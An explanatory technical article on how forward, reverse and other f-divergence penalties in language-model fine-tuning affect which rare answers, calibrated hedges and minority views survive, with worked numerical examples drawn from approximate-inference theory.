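# What mode-seeking and mass-covering regularizers preserve from a pretrained model

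## Background: fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the base model

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and acquires facts, skills, opinions and habits of speech. Fine-tuning then trains the model for a narrower aim, such as following instructions, pleasing human raters or solving mathematics problems. Much of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can change the model a great deal, so most developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's distance from the model they started with.

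There are several ways to measure distance from the base model, and a common view is that the choice determines how much of that model survives. On this view, "mode-seeking" measures let rare behaviour die out, while "mass-covering" ones keep it. Both terms come from approximate inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Beyond Reverse KL*, linking the usual mode-seeking penalty to less varied output and, citing earlier work, to a limited range of political views.

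### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, and that the model fixes a probability for each of them without listing them. All of these probabilities are above zero because the last step of the computation, the softmax, exponentiates a score for each token, and an exponential is always positive.

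An "answer" in the everyday sense is a large group of such texts. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts with that meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimate such sums by sampling many replies to a question, using a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and counting how often each short answer appears.

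### Reward minus a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0.

If fine-tuning only maximized the reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a handful if there are ties, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a second-best text lowers the average reward. Imperfect rewards cause further problems. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden changes of language,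 and readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers among the signs that optimization has gone too far.

The standard remedy is to maximize

expected reward − β · D(policy, base).

The policy is the model in training, seen as a distribution over answers. The base model is the model before this fine-tuning step, D is a divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and β is the penalty strength. With β at 0.1, each unit of divergence cancels out 0.1 of average reward. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that some developers set β to zero and optimize the reward alone.

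Lambert and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) both describe the usual reference, or "base model", as one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. If that step removed some pretrained behaviour, a penalty for leaving the fine-tuned model does nothing to restore that behaviour.

### Two directions of the same divergence

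The most common D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and it changes with the order of the two distributions:

reverse KL = KL(policy‖base) = Σ policy(y) · log [policy(y) / base(y)]

forward KL = KL(base‖policy) = Σ base(y) · log [base(y) / policy(y)]

The sums run over all answers y. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own answers, and it is large when the policy often gives answers that were unlikely under the base model. Forward KL is an average over the base model's answers, and it is large when the policy has made those answers unlikely. According to Lambert, reverse KL is the penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. It is also convenient to estimate, because the developer can sample an answer from the policy and subtract its log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the policy.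 An answer that the policy has stopped giving does not appear in the sample.

Suppose a base model responds to a prompt with answer A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. Fine-tuning then removes C and shares its 5% between A and B in proportion, so that A rises to 73.7% and B to 26.3%. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 1/0.95, so the reverse KL is log(1/0.95), or about 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The forward KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.05 · log(0.05/0).

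*TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, gives the general rule. As the probability of a covered answer falls to zero, its term in the forward KL grows without limit, while its term in the reverse KL is exactly zero once the answer is gone. Collapsing onto a single mode still incurs a reverse KL penalty, because the lost probability moves to the remaining answer and increases its term. The penalty is 0.36 nats if everything moves to A and 3.0 nats if everything moves to C, so the paper overstates the case when it says that a policy can collapse this way without penalty.

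Forward KL's infinite penalty is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. The realistic case is a large reduction. If fine-tuning reduces the probability of C a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, the reverse KL is about 0.048 nats and the forward KL about 0.18. Forward KL is still stricter by a factor of nearly four, but a change in β could make up that difference.

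Both KL penalties are smaller for rarer answers. If the base model gives an answer 0.1% of the time and the policy cuts that probability a hundredfold, the reverse KL is about 0.0009 nats and the forward KL about 0.0036. For forward KL to reach the 0.18 nats of the earlier cut, the policy would have to reduce the probability by a factor with eighty digits. So at any finite penalty strength, even forward KL protects very rare behaviour only weakly. The average reward that depends on such a rare answer is also small, and how the two balance is a question for the theory of the optimum. Sampling weakens the protection further. A set of 1,000 base-model answers to the prompt has about a 37% chance of not including this one, in which case a forward KL estimate from that set would not detect the reduction.

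*TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that if the forward KL is below δ, no answer's probability has changed by more than √(δ/2). This bound is useful for common answers, but when δ is 0.0036 it allows a change of about four percentage points, which is forty times the rare answer's entire probability. The inequality also holds for reverse KL, so it gives no reason to prefer either direction.

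### The wider family

Both KLs are f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the base model's answers, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and u = policy(y)/base(y) for each answer y. The choice of f, called the generator, determines how much the divergence penalizes answers that have become rarer (u below 1) or more common (u above 1). The table applies five generators to the example. Its last column adds a change in the other direction, in which C rises from 5% to 50% and A and B shrink in proportion.

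| Divergence | Generator f(u) | C removed | C cut a hundredfold | C raised to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (α = 0) | u log u | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.83 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 2(√u − 1)² | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.61 |
| Forward KL (α = 1) | −log u | infinite | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.053 | 0.052 | 4.3 |

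Because β can rescale any row, the ratios within a row matter more than the absolute values. Under reverse KL, the penalty for raising C to 50% is about seventeen times the penalty for cutting it a hundredfold. The ratio is less than three under forward KL and more than eighty under chi-squared. Chi-squared is therefore more lopsided than reverse KL, with a strong penalty for new emphasis on rare answers and very little for losing them. Of the five, only forward KL becomes infinite when an answer is removed entirely.

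The α-divergences form a continuous path between the two KLs, with the generator (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)). Here and below, α = 0 means reverse KL and α = 1 means forward KL, as in Wang and colleagues. Some papers reverse this convention. For Kruszewski and colleagues, α = 0 is forward KL and α = 1 is reverse KL, so their "low α" is a high α here, and only α = ½ means the same in both. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also print the Jensen-Shannon generator without the usual factor of ½, which doubles the divergence and makes the same β twice as strong.

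### Distance from the base model or from the target

Papers in this field measure divergence from one of two distributions. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses the model that training started with. Kruszewski and colleagues use a target distribution, the one that training aims at, which in their case is the base model with all incorrect answers filtered out. Suppose a checker accepts A and B and rejects C, to which the base model gives some probability. A policy with A at 73.7%, B at 26.3% and C at zero then matches this target, so its forward KL from the target is zero, while its forward KL from the base model is infinite. "Mass-covering" therefore means keeping every correct answer when the divergence is measured from the target, and keeping every answer, right or wrong, when it is measured from the base model. The two distances are easy to confuse because the standard method involves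 both. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing reward minus a reverse KL penalty to the base model amounts to minimizing the reverse KL to a target, the base model reweighted by the exponentiated reward. They state explicitly that this second divergence differs from the penalty. For forward KL, however, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) finds that a penalty to the base model does not produce the gradient of a forward KL to the target, and that the target of the penalized objective may not be mass-covering.

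### What it means to preserve a behaviour

In the weakest sense, a behaviour survives if it is still possible. Almost any behaviour of a language model meets this standard, because every text keeps some probability. But a behaviour can become impossible even without fine-tuning. Many deployed systems use top-p sampling, which at each step keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.9 to 0.95 according to Aboulalaâ, and discards the rest. If A, B and C were single tokens, a threshold of 0.9 would keep A and B and always discard C.

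In a much stricter sense, a behaviour is preserved only if it is still as probable as before. Users notice something in between, which is whether the model still produces the behaviour by default, in reply to an ordinary prompt. At 5%, C appears in one reply in twenty. After a hundredfold cut, it appears in one in two thousand, too rarely for most people to notice.

A behaviour that a model doesn't show by default may still be recoverable by prompting. In *Verbalized Sampling*, five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same pun about being mugged, whereas one request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different jokes. On creative writing, prompts of this kind recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had hidden much of the variety without destroying it, but weaker evidence that the original proportions survive, since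 a varied list can have quite different proportions from the base model's. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes the related point that restoring diversity is no substitute for preserving a specific distribution.

A model can even retain knowledge in its internal computations that sampling fails to bring out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three instruction-tuned models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge correctness from the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A divergence between output distributions is therefore an incomplete measure of what a model has kept, although the experiment does not show whether fine-tuning hid those answers or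 pretraining never made them likely.

### Three kinds of behaviour and how to measure them

Rare knowledge and rare solutions are correct answers that the model gives with low probability. It is often enough for the model to produce such an answer within a reasonable number of attempts. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out. Suppose C is the only correct answer. If the model gives C with probability 5%, 128 attempts find it 99.9% of the time. After the hundredfold cut to 0.05%, they find it 6% of the time.

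Researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 minus the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses k = 128 for AIME, a very hard mathematics competition with 30 problems in each test set, and k = 16 for the easier MATH benchmark, on the grounds that hard problems need many attempts to show what a model can solve. Pass@k counts solved problems, not different solutions, so if A and C are both correct, losing C leaves the score as high as before, or higher.

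A model can hedge in two ways. It can give an answer such as "I don't know", whose probability fine-tuning can raise or lower like that of any other answer. The reward often discourages such answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an observation by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. A model can also hedge by spreading probability across answers, and this spread can serve as its confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

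Suppose A is right on 70% of prompts like the one in the example, so the base model, which gives A a probability of 70%, is calibrated on them. Fine-tuning that raises A's probability to 95% without improving accuracy makes the model overconfident by 25 points, yet the reverse KL is only 0.20 nats. But closeness to the base model is not a goal in itself, because if fine-tuning did make A right 95% of the time, a model that still gave A 70% would be underconfident.

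For minority viewpoints, the relevant sense of "preserved" is the strict one, in which a view keeps its share of the replies. If 5% of a base model's replies to a political question express some view and fine-tuning cuts that to 0.5%, nine tenths of the share is lost, even though a patient user could still find the view by asking a few hundred times. The natural test therefore compares the fine-tuned model's proportions with those of the base model or of a human population.

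Entropy is a rougher, general measure of spread. It is the average of −log p over a model's answers. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and log 3, about 1.10 nats, if it gives three answers equally often. In the example, it falls from 0.75 to 0.58 when C disappears. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the reverse KL into the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its answers under the base model, so the supposedly mode-seeking penalty also rewards spread. However, entropy doesn't depend on which answers hold the probability. If A and C swapped their 70% and 5% shares, the entropy would still be 0.75, but the KL between the original and swapped distributions would be 1.7 nats in either direction.

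## Theory from approximate inference: when the two directions differ

Bayesian statistics turns data into a probability distribution over whatever is unknown. For most realistic problems that distribution is too complicated to calculate with, so statisticians replace it with the closest member of a simpler family, such as the Gaussians (bell curves). This is called approximate inference, and the divergence they choose defines "closest". Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, showed that six well-known algorithms work this way and differ in the divergence they minimize.

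In this section, p is the complicated distribution and q is the one fitted to it, so reverse KL is KL(q‖p) and forward KL is KL(p‖q). In fine-tuning, q is the policy and p is either the base model or the target distribution. The theory in this section covers only how well one distribution can imitate another, with no reward involved.

### One Gaussian and two peaks

The standard example, from Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), fits a single Gaussian to a distribution with two separated peaks. In a one-dimensional version that is easy to check by hand, p is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.

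Forward KL is smallest when the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as p. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 4² = 17, so the standard deviation is about 4.1. This fit covers both peaks but is highest at 0, midway between them. It puts 37% of its probability between −2 and 2, where p has only 2.3%. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh warn that such a fit centres on implausible values. They add that most variational methods in machine learning minimize reverse KL instead, partly because people are better at optimizing it.

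Under reverse KL, the best Gaussian q sits almost exactly on one of p's two peaks. There, q is twice as high as p, because half of p's probability is on the other peak. So log(q/p) is log 2 nearly everywhere q has probability, and the divergence is 0.69 nats.

| Fitted Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| On one peak (mean 4, standard deviation 1) | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Across both (mean 0, standard deviation 4.1) | 2.1 | 0.72 |

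If the peaks are equal, chance or the starting point determines which one the approximation keeps. Otherwise, a peak's total probability matters more than its height. Minka fitted a Gaussian to a mixture of one tall, narrow peak and one short, wide peak. Under the most strongly mode-seeking divergences, the Gaussian fitted the peak with more total probability.

### Zero-forcing, zero-avoiding and the path between them

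Both results follow from the formulas. Reverse KL averages log(q/p) over q. The ratio q/p is very large wherever p is close to zero and q is not, so a good fit must have q near zero wherever p is, a property called zero-forcing. A Gaussian that covered both peaks would also cover the valley between them, where q/p would be largest. Forward KL averages log(p/q) over p, so a good fit can't have q near zero where p has substantial probability. Textbooks call this zero-avoiding. Minka uses the older terms "exclusive" for reverse KL and "inclusive" for forward KL.

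Minka also derives the penalty for leaving a value x out of the fit entirely, which is p(x)/(1 − α) across the α family. Under reverse KL (α = 0), the penalty is p(x), the probability lost. It is twice that at α = ½, ten times that at α = 0.9, and grows without limit as α approaches 1, which is forward KL. This formula explains why the earlier table shows about 0.05 and 0.10 for removing the 5% answer C.

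Another of Minka's examples shows that the fit changes very unevenly as the divergence moves from one KL to the other. In it, two yes-or-no variables always agree, but the fit must treat them as independent. For a text version, suppose the answer to a question is "New York" with probability ¾ and "Los Angeles" with probability ¼, and the fitted distribution must draw the first and second words independently. The table applies Minka's formula, with each fit rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 100%.

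| Distribution | New York | Los Angeles | Mixed-up names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original p | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Fit at any α up to ½ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fit at α = 0.6 | 93.0% | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Fit at α = 0.75 | 70.3% | 2.6% | 27.1% |
| Fit at α = 1 (forward KL) | 56.3% | 6.3% | 37.5% |

Here every α from 0 (reverse KL) to 0.5 gives the same collapsed answer, and all of the change happens between 0.5 and 1. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily bring the answer halfway to covering.

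Forward KL keeps "Los Angeles", but at only a quarter of its original share. Minka notes that the more common answer becomes nine times as likely as "Los Angeles", when it should be three times as likely. The fit preserves the frequency of each word taken alone ("Los" still comes first 25% of the time), but it also gives probability to names like "New Angeles". A mass-covering fit from a poor approximating family therefore also fails at preservation in the strict sense that matters for minority viewpoints.

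### A single peak that comes out too narrow

Zero-forcing has an effect even when there is only one peak. Bishop's example is a Gaussian over two correlated variables, fitted by a distribution that treats them as independent. If each variable has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the fitted variances are

reverse KL: σ²(1 − ρ²)

forward KL: σ²

Under reverse KL, the best distribution for one variable is proportional to the exponential of the average of log p over the other variable's fitted distribution. For a Gaussian, this gives the variable's variance when the other is known, which is smaller than its overall variance. At a correlation of 0.9, the fitted variance is 0.19σ², so the fitted standard deviation is less than half the true one. Forward KL matches the spread of each variable, but its fit ignores the correlation and so covers many combinations that are very unlikely under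 p.

Reverse KL makes the fit too narrow, but by much less than Minka claims. He says that if p consists of 100 identical Gaussians in a row, forming a plateau, the best fit under a zero-forcing divergence is only as wide as one of them. This is roughly right for negative α, which includes chi-squared (α = −1, up to a constant factor). Under reverse KL, if the Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1 and are spaced one unit apart, the best fit has a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 29 for the plateau.

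A narrow fit leads to overconfident predictions. In a small experiment, Minka fitted single Gaussians to random mixtures of two Gaussians and compared how much probability each mixture and its fit placed above zero. The error was smallest at α = 1. Mode-seeking divergences did worse because they tended to put all the probability on one side. They did better when the peaks were copies of each other that differed only in how the model's parts were numbered, because covering every copy wastes the fit's limited capacity. Paraphrases are a similar case in language, since a model that stops writing "It's Paris" and always writes "Paris" has lost very little.

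### The condition: a family too poor to match

In all of these examples, the two KL divergences have different optima because q is restricted to a family that does not contain p. A single Gaussian cannot have two peaks, and drawing two words independently cannot produce both "New York" and "Los Angeles" without also producing mixed-up names such as "New Angeles". If the family contained p, both divergences would have the same unique optimum, q = p, because each is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

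*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* compares the two directions of KL divergence on a simple and a flexible family of distributions. When the fitted distribution is a two-parameter Gaussian, one direction gives a mode-seeking fit and the other a mass-covering fit. When it is a flexible categorical distribution, with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, minimizing either KL closely reproduces a target with several peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues count large pretrained models among the flexible families. They also argue that in reward maximization, the number of surviving modes depends mostly on factors other than the KL direction.

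Minka had given similar advice twenty years earlier. If the family fits well, the choice of divergence doesn't matter, because all of them give similar results. This is because when q/p is close to 1 for every outcome, both KLs are approximately ½ Σ (q − p)²/p, so they rank the candidates the same way.

"For every outcome" is a demanding requirement, though, and it is most likely to fail for rare answers. Suppose a fit has a remaining divergence of 0.001 nats, which is excellent by ordinary standards. If that is reverse KL, the fit may have removed a group of answers that made up 0.1% of p, whereas if it is forward KL, the fit can have reduced that group's probability by a factor of about six at most. So even for a family that is nearly rich enough, the direction can determine what happens to the rarest behaviour.

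### How rich is a language model?

Papers on language models often use the terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" as if they applied directly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL from the example answers, as mode-covering because the learned distribution's range contains the examples' range. That is true of any language model with a softmax output, however it was trained. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning models to reverse KL and calls forward KL the "ideal solution". Whether such statements hold depends on how close a language model comes to the flexible case.

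For a single prompt, a language model can represent the target distribution p very closely. It generates each word based on the previous ones, so it can follow "Los" with "Angeles" and "New" with "York", and the problem in Minka's example doesn't arise. If p is the base model, the policy can match it exactly, because fine-tuning normally adjusts the weights of that same network and starts from p, where the divergence is zero. Forward and reverse KL penalties are therefore both minimized at the base model, and the theory about families that can't represent p gives no reason to expect that reverse KL alone would make the policy drop anything.

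The case for limited capacity is stronger when p is the true distribution of human language, which Aboulalaâ points out generally lies outside the family of distributions a transformer (the usual network design) can represent. The network compresses the whole context into a vector of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 numbers, which determine the scores of 10,000 to 100,000 possible tokens. Pretraining minimizes forward KL to a sample of human text, so the textbook picture fits this stage best. Aboulalaâ links the direction of the divergence to hallucination, which would correspond to the probability that the broad Gaussian places in the valley. But a limit on how well the base model matches human language is not evidence that a policy can't match the base model.

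The target distribution is a harder case. To sample one token at a time from the filtered target that Kruszewski and colleagues use, a policy would have to multiply the base model's probability for each token by

chance of a correct answer after adding the token / chance of a correct answer before adding it,

where both chances assume that the base model writes the rest. On a hard mathematics problem, knowing these chances at the first token can be nearly as difficult as solving the problem. A policy may well be unable to represent this target exactly, and then the two directions can favour different compromises.

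Even a model that can freely adjust its answers to one prompt can't adjust them independently for every prompt, because the same weights serve them all. Aboulalaâ notes that contexts with similar continuations end up with similar internal vectors, so what a model learns in one context carries over to others. This makes generalization possible, but how much the lack of independence matters probably depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model and how many prompts the penalty covers.

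Even with a perfectly flexible family, training may stop before it reaches the optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that with a small β the reward dominates the gradient, and that training then sacrifices diversity even if the target is diverse. This is plausible as a claim about the path to the optimum, but not about the optimum itself, which for a rich enough family is the target. In the earlier example with answers A (70%), B (25%) and C (5%), suppose that A and B are correct and that each answer has its own adjustable score. Under plain gradient ascent on the reward, a correct answer's score rises in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer, so A's score rises faster than B's although both earn the same reward. By the time C has fallen from 5% to 0.05%, B has dropped from 25% to about 5%, whereas in the target it would be at 26%. A weak penalty would eventually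 restore B, but a developer who stops training once the reward levels off may stop before that happens.

The direction of the penalty affects the speed of that recovery. In the same three-answer model, the gradients on an answer's score are

reverse KL: q · (log(q/p) − KL(q‖p))

forward KL: q − p

where p and q are the answer's original and current probabilities. The reverse KL gradient has q as a factor, so it fades as the answer disappears. If C has fallen from 5% to 0.05%, forward KL pulls it back about 21 times as strongly as reverse KL. If C has fallen ten-thousandfold, the ratio is about a thousand. No fixed β compensates for this, because the ratio depends on how much of the answer is already gone. Optimizers that rescale the steps for each parameter, such as Adam, can narrow the gap.

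Sampling noise adds to the problem because training code estimates these gradients from a limited number of answers. With C at 0.05%, a batch of 32 answers from the policy has a 98% chance of not containing C at all, and when C does appear, its correction is large and abrupt. A batch of 32 answers from the base model misses C only 19% of the time, however rare the policy has made it. This noise may explain a result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, where a model earned the same reward for answering 1 or 2 and all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a single answer. Most of those runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, but at least one settled on 2, which an optimum that keeps the base model's proportions can't explain.

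Forward KL avoids this noise only if the samples come from p. When they come from the policy q, each sample needs a weight of p/q, which becomes huge for answers the policy has almost stopped producing. Kruszewski and colleagues cap a term based on this ratio to keep training stable, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* replaces forward KL with a mean squared error for the same reason. Both changes weaken forward KL's main advantage, its pull on nearly lost answers.

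## Theory of the optimum: what each penalty does to a low-reward or rare answer

Adding a reward to the objective moves the best policy from the base model to the target distribution, which maximizes reward minus penalty. Each divergence has its own target distribution. The formulas below apply to one prompt at a time. They assume that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training reaches the optimum, so a trained model may differ from the target they describe.

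### A formula for the target

For each answer y, let r(y) be its reward and u(y) the ratio policy(y)/base(y). Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the expected reward by the difference in r. It changes the penalty by β times the difference in f′(u), the slope of the generator. At the optimum no such move helps, so r(y) − βf′(u(y)) has the same value for every answer the policy still gives. Calling that value λ and solving for u gives

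policy(y) / base(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′, and λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Wang and colleagues derive this formula for f-DPO, their method for training on preference data under different divergences. They first print a simpler version with the constant outside the inverse, but among the divergences considered here that version is correct only for reverse KL.

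The ratios average to 1 over the base model's answers, so the answer with the highest reward has a ratio of at least 1. This limits how much probability any other answer can lose. The last four columns of the table show the smallest fraction of its original probability that an answer can keep when its reward is 0.5β, 5β, 20β or 100β below the best. An answer falls to this minimum only if the best answer already had nearly all the probability under the base model. To make the rows comparable, these columns use a strength of 4β for Jensen-Shannon and β/2 for chi-squared, so that all five penalties have the same effect when reward gaps are tiny.

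| Penalty | Policy/base at the optimum | 0.5β | 5β | 20β | 100β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 − (λ − r)/(2β), or 0 if negative | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | proportional to exp(r/β) | 0.61 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1/(2 exp(2(λ − r)/β) − 1) | 0.64 | 0.043 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²² |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | (1 + (λ − r)/(2β))⁻² | 0.64 | 0.082 | 0.0083 | 0.0004 |
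| Forward KL | β/(λ − r) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |

The choice of penalty hardly matters until the reward gap between answers is large. Under reverse KL, the lower-reward answer's probability shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. Under forward KL, it shrinks only in proportion to one over the gap. The α-divergences in between follow a power law, which for α = ½ is one over the square of the gap. Jensen-Shannon is symmetric, but its tail is exponential, so it treats answers with very low rewards much more like reverse KL than forward KL. Chi-squared gives such answers zero probability.

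*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the reverse KL formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The exponential in the formula is never zero, so every answer keeps some probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, the better answer becomes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. No one could distinguish the worse answer's probability from zero, so the proof guarantees only that the answer remains technically possible.

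If these were the only two answers, a forward KL penalty of the same strength would give them probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%. GX-Chen and colleagues would still call this collapse, since they count a target as multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. But 128 attempts would find the 0.5% answer 47% of the time, so the two targets would score very differently on a pass@k test.

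### Different penalties at the same average reward

Since β can rescale any penalty, we can compare penalties more fairly by adjusting β for each one until every target has the same average reward. Suppose the base model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The targets below all have an average reward of 0.964, up from the base model's 0.775.

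| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Chi-squared | 0.186 | 92.9% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | 0.242 | 93.0% | 6.9% | 0.13% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.751 | 93.1% | 6.7% | 0.22% |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 0.164 | 93.2% | 6.5% | 0.34% |
| Forward KL | 0.100 | 93.3% | 6.2% | 0.47% |

Forward KL leaves C with almost four times as much probability as reverse KL does, but takes more from B. All five penalties cut C's probability by at least a factor of ten, so the mass-covering penalty preserves C only in comparison with reverse KL. The ratio between the two grows as the developer pushes for more reward. At an average reward of 0.99, forward KL leaves C at 0.13% and reverse KL at 0.01%.

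Forward KL helps C, the answer with the lowest reward. This is desirable if C is an honest "I don't know" that scores zero, or a reasonable view that the reward model scores too low, but if C is wrong, forward KL preserves an error.

### Answers with equal rewards

In the general formula, an answer's ratio depends only on its reward, so two answers with the same reward keep the proportions they had under the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for both KLs, and the formula extends it to every penalty in the table, at any β, except total variation distance, whose f′ takes only two values and has no inverse. So if fine-tuning drops one of two equally good answers, the choice among these penalties can't be the reason, at least not through its effect on the optimum. Either the rewards were not equal, perhaps because a reward model slightly preferred one style, or the optimization went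 wrong.

In the earlier "1 or 2" experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write it in a required format. They trained it with a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, and different runs collapsed onto different answers. The target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every penalty strength, so it can't explain this difference. The result points to optimization as the cause.

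When rewards are only 1 or 0, all correct answers share one ratio in the target and all incorrect answers share another. The policy's accuracy determines both ratios, because the probabilities of the correct answers must add up to the accuracy and all the probabilities must add up to 100%. So on any given prompt, all five penalties have the same target if each penalty's β is set to give the same accuracy.

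Suppose a base model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, 19% with a common method and 1% with a rare one. If training raises accuracy to 90%, the optimal policy uses the common method in 85.5% of attempts and the rare one in 4.5%, whether the penalty is forward KL, reverse KL or chi-squared. If a rare correct solution disappears during training with verifiable rewards, the cause is therefore something other than this optimum, such as sampling noise, stopping early, or the effect of training on other prompts.

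GX-Chen and colleagues see the same result as a defect. They point out that lowering β never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, and that a target that inherits a 19-to-1 ratio from the base model is close to having a single mode. That is a fair complaint if the goal is varied solutions, but the target is ideal for preserving the base model's proportions among answers of equal merit.

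*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward. On this account, a KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so a developer has to tune β carefully to avoid degenerate behaviour. The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If the software treats that divisor as a constant at each step, training becomes a forward KL fit to a distribution proportional to the reward. This removes the pressure to collapse, but without a KL penalty it also makes equally rewarded outcomes equally likely, whatever their shares in the base model.

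### Rare answers with higher rewards

A rare answer can also be better than the common ones. Under reverse KL, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers in the target is

log [target(y₁)/target(y₂)] = log [base(y₁)/base(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The rarer of two answers becomes the more likely one when its reward advantage exceeds β times the logarithm of their probability ratio under the base model. An answer that is a thousand times rarer needs an advantage of 0.69 at β = 0.1, but only 0.007 at β = 0.001. A weak penalty therefore lets a rare answer displace a common one whose reward is only slightly lower. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 100 possible tokens, including two with high rewards, a common one at 0.75 and a rarer one at 1. The formula predicts a switch to the rarer token as β falls below 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and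 0.10.

The divergences differ greatly in how much they let a rare answer's probability increase. With rewards between 0 and 1, reverse KL can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Chi-squared can multiply it by at most 1 + 1/(2β), which is 6 at the same β. Forward KL has no such limit. If the only correct answer has a base probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, its probability at the optimum is 90% under forward KL, 2.2% under reverse KL and 0.0006% under chi-squared.

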